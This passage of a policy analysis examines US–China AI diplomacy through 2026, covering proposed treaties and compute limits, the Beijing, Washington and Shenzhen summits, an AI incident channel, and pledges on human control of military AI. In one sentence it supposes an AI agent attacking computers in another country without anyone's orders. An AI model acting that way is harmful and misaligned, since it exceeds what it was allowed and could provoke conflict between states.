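A breakdown would be less dangerous if the countries had fewer chips to resume the race with. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests a version of the plan that limits capabilities mainly by limiting compute instead of algorithms, which would also be easier to enforce. China would then have less reason to fear America's larger stock of chips, but both countries would lose some of the economic growth expected under Plan A.

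A US–China agreement could also fail because other countries catch up. MIRI expects that a pause binding only these two would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up, less than half of Finke's five-year term. Finke includes a right to withdraw largely for this reason, and would leave it out if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Astral Codex Ten sees less risk, arguing that no other country can do much with AI.

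The draft treaty would ban chip sales to outsiders to keep them behind. As a last resort, it would let members sabotage or attack facilities where people were trying to build superintelligence. Plan A relies more on rewards, offering other countries data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Both approaches depend on American and Chinese control of the chip supply, so a pause between the two countries could last only as long as others remained well behind both.

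## What the two governments have said and agreed

By early December 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government had publicly offered to accept a binding limit on AI development. They had agreed to talk about AI's risks and to warn each other about serious incidents. American officials also reported an understanding that people should stay involved in military decisions. Neither country would lose its position in AI by keeping these promises, so the diplomatic record is better evidence of how each government sees the race than of what it would give up to end it.

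### What each side wants from AI

American officials usually describe AI as a race with China. The Trump administration titled its AI strategy of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In the strategy, the administration uses "winning" in a fairly broad sense. It expects the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" to set the world's technical standards, and it wants allies to buy American chips and models.

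Some officials also see the lead as a defence. On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On this view, a treaty that gave up the lead would make the United States less safe even if China complied fully.

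Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI throughout the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should become self-reliant in AI chips and software and let practical applications guide development. China's official goal since 2017 has been to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

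### Is Beijing racing towards superhuman AI?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Critics replied that the commission had shown little evidence of a Chinese government programme to race against. Rendall and colleagues likewise judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

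Chinese documents leave it unclear whether the state is racing to build AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or the kind of general-purpose AI that already runs chatbots. Companies have been clearer about their aims. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. These are private ambitions, not state policy, but companies also drive the American race, so China could be racing even without a known state project.

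Beijing's approach to chips is better evidence of what it expects from AI. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and expected whoever built it first to dominate, would probably buy every good chip on sale. Beijing has instead restricted imports, even though Washington opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026. Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers. He said they were trying to build their own chip industry and were probably many years behind.

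This looks like preparation for a long contest, though there are other possible explanations. Beijing may fear that Washington will cut off the supply again, and some companies have rented or smuggled the chips they need. Even so, this is hard to reconcile with a crash programme.

The evidence suggests that several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, while the state mainly pursues wide use of AI and independence from American suppliers. Outsiders could easily miss a secret programme, and Beijing could change course quickly. But for now, its apparent priorities give it little reason to make concessions in exchange for an American pause.

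### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, unlike the military understanding that American officials reported two years later.

Both governments could easily agree not to let computers make launch decisions. The United States had already made the same promise in 2022, together with Britain and France, and neither the US nor the Chinese military was known to want computers in that role. Neither government gave the other a way to check that it was keeping the agreement.

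The American lead was unusually wide in 2024. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva that May, the month when China's lag was longest in Epoch AI's series. The United States was therefore willing to talk, and to agree on one narrow rule, when it was far ahead.

The Geneva talks had no second round. In July 2024 Beijing also suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. AI talks can lapse over unrelated disputes in the same way.

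### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. The White House fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm exports, and new boards for trade and investment. It has no item on AI.

AI came up when Trump and Xi met in Beijing. The Sinocism newsletter's account of the first day, *Trump meets Xi*, has AI in its headline but reports few concrete results of any kind. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credits the meeting with helping to move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the newly announced channels for consultation would achieve.

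Xi's visit to Washington from September 23 to 25 produced more specific agreements. AI is the seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of results. The governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November and create a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

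The American text is almost the same as the Chinese one. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In the American text, the next exchange is promised "by" November instead of "in" November, and the forum is called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text kept "AI".

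The two governments still used different terms for AI in November. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (Yang and Wang, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen meeting, uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI in Xi's remarks and the term for superintelligence (SI) only in Trump's. Trump's term can mislead readers because he uses it for AI in general, while researchers use it for AI far more capable than any person. A promise to cooperate on "SI" therefore need not concern superhuman systems.

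Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, presumably because officials had already discussed AI in the trade consultations before the summit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges in those consultations "candid, in-depth and constructive". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent used the meetings to work on the incident channel.

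Some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. It could still help if an AI agent in one country attacked computers in the other without anyone's orders, since a quick message might stop the victim from treating the attack as the other government's doing.

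A warning channel cannot replace verification, because a government secretly training a banned model would not report it. The channel also works only if the other government answers. In February 2023, Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

### What happened in Shenzhen

On November 10, Bessent gave a speech in New York about the coming summit. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but said both countries should have no illusions about their differences.

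Of these plans, the exchange on testing would help a future treaty most. It could be a first step towards shared tests. Evaluators can also compare methods without handing over a model or its scores.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and Trump and Xi did discuss AI there on November 19. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention a session between officials, and neither does AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview after the trip. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it.

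Reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" are also overstated. The phrase comes from an NBC interview with Trump, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", but added that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition". Neither Chinese account includes the phrase. It is best read as Trump's description of a friendly conversation, since an agreement without terms wouldn't limit what either government does.

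The understanding on military decisions also rests on American testimony. Bessent described the understanding to CNBC the day after the meeting in two ways, one broader than the other. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". This would include a drone choosing its target, or a missile-defence system that has to fire faster than a person can react. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which might cover only the decision to launch an attack.

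The Chinese accounts do not mention military AI, although Xi's call for AI to remain under human control is consistent with either version. Neither side has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 2024 | People control the decision to use them | The same |
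| Dialogue, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence Dialogue", next exchange by November | "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November |
| Incidents, September 2026 | A communication channel | The same |
| Guardrails, November 2026 | Trump: "at least minimum guardrails", undefined | No mention |
| Military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent: humans always involved | No mention |
| Human control of AI in general, November 2026 | Bessent: human judgement in command | Xi: AI always under human control |

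The two governments' accounts agree closely where officials negotiated a text in advance, but differ where one side described a conversation afterwards. The Shenzhen understandings are therefore weaker evidence of Chinese consent than the September ones. However, the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to write an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", and they could use it to put the AI commitments in writing.

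### What each side has refused or left out

Trump accepted the incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he said, "I oppose strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI", and that he would not allow them. That position fits his remark about minimum guardrails only if the minimum is very low.

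The Trump administration has opposed global rules on AI. At the United Nations in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

Trump's reluctance in September is the most direct sign in the record that a government's view of its own position affects the limits it will accept. He cited the American lead, not a fear that China would cheat, so better inspections alone would not answer his objection. Terms that preserved the lead might, but Beijing would have little reason to accept them.

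Beijing sounds more willing than Washington to cooperate on AI. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. At the White House in September 2026, Xi said the two countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". A few days later, China called the new dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

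But none of these statements includes an offer to cap training, allow inspections of Chinese data centres or restrict open-weight releases. Beijing has also declined to endorse some international commitments, including a statement on responsible military AI that about 60 countries supported at a conference in Seoul in September 2024.

### Does Xi fear AI, or American AI?

Xi's calls for coordination could come from worry about dangerous AI, from a follower's interest in slowing the leader, or from both.

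Xi speaks in similar terms when addressing Chinese officials, which is one sign that the worry is real. At a Politburo session in April 2025, he warned that AI brought risks the country had never faced before. Since 2023, China has also required its developers to submit many public chatbots for a security assessment. These rules mostly concern political content and social stability, though, and they don't cap the training of powerful models. An official framework from September 2025 goes further and lists loss of human control among AI's risks.

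The tactical explanation is that China trails, so it has something to gain from any limit that slows the United States more than itself. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interprets Beijing's conduct in May as an attempt to gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. A trailing country that expects the gap to narrow would want this.

However, if Xi mainly wanted to slow American developers, he would have good reason to demand a pause or an equal cap on compute, since both would hold back the United States more than China. He has not publicly asked for either, and "communication and coordination" alone would not slow any developer.

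Both motives are probably present. Xi's warnings at home are hard to dismiss as a message to Washington, but his position has not yet required him to give anything up. An offer that did would be better evidence of China's motives. Beijing could, for example, propose that neither country publish the weights of models with strong hacking skills. China would give up more than the United States under that rule, because its companies release most of the best open-weight models. A government that wanted only to slow the United States would have little reason to suggest it.

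Trump's statements are hard to interpret for the opposite reason. He may be more worried in private than he sounds, because either side in the bargaining examples can get better terms by appearing unafraid. But his opposition to strict AI regulation at home, where he has no bargain with Beijing to protect, is a simpler explanation for his statements.

### Why the governments talked in 2026

The American list of results did not include AI in May but did in September. AI may have been added because the capability gap was closing, because AI risk was causing alarm, or because both governments wanted another success for their trade diplomacy.

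Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July, between the two summits, and CAISI's tests both gave officials some reason to think the gap was closing. If that is why Washington entered talks, we would expect American officials to have cited Chinese progress as a reason for an agreement, and to have offered Beijing something in return for restraint while the US still had an advantage.

The two governments have said little and agreed on little. Berkowitz sees the September pact as an acknowledgement that China is a serious competitor. But Bessent used the competition mainly as an argument for staying ahead, and the rule against large overseas chip rentals took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. A country that thinks it can stop its lead from shrinking has less reason to bargain over it. Washington had also opened talks on AI in 2024, when the measured gap was at its widest.

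Alarm about AI fits the timing better. In the weeks before the September summit, a researcher resigned from Anthropic in protest and a senior colleague warned publicly that AI might kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back development. ABC News reports that such remarks helped create the conditions for the summit.

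The incident channel and the planned exchange on testing both deal with accidents and misuse, which threaten both countries. This is what we would expect if alarm led to the agreements. But an alarmed government should also be willing to give something up to reduce the danger, and Trump had played down the need to slow development that same month. Even Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

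Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete. She thinks this makes aggressive joint action very difficult. If she is right, alarm about AI could put it on the agenda without changing what either leader would sign.

Trade diplomacy best explains the form of the agreements. Officials discussed AI inside the trade consultations, and the treasury secretary handled it. Both leaders wanted their summits to go well, and promises to talk are an easy way to add to the results. Trade diplomacy also explains why the agreements are vague, because negotiators who mainly want a calm relationship have no reason to define "guardrail" or "incident" if the definition might start an argument.

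Other issues also competed with AI for the leaders' attention. In May, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue in the relationship, according to Geopolitechs' *Trump-Xi Summit Day One*. In Shenzhen, the leaders also had tariffs, farm exports and Iran to discuss, and they spent more than an hour with Vladimir Putin in their first three-way talks, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026). The White House's fact sheet on Trump's trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), also mentions economic growth before security in its title.

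Wang Zichen, a Chinese analyst at the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, offers a more hopeful version of the trade explanation. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes him as seeing an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" through regular contact between officials. But trade alone doesn't explain why AI joined the list in September, because the trade talks were just as busy in May.

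The best explanation is probably a combination of public alarm and trade. Alarm made AI a natural subject for the September summit, and the trade talks provided the officials, the schedule and the reason to avoid anything difficult. The narrowing capability gap seems to have influenced American chip policy more than diplomacy. Neither government has proposed a treaty, so none of this shows how either would respond to one.

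The next few months could help distinguish between the explanations. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce expires in January 2027. If trade diplomacy is sustaining the AI dialogue, the dialogue should end if the truce collapses or a dispute breaks out over Taiwan, as the nuclear talks did in 2024 over Taiwan. If alarm about AI is sustaining it, the dialogue should survive a trade quarrel and become more ambitious after a serious AI incident. If the closing gap in AI capabilities matters most, the United States should offer better terms after China produces another strong model.
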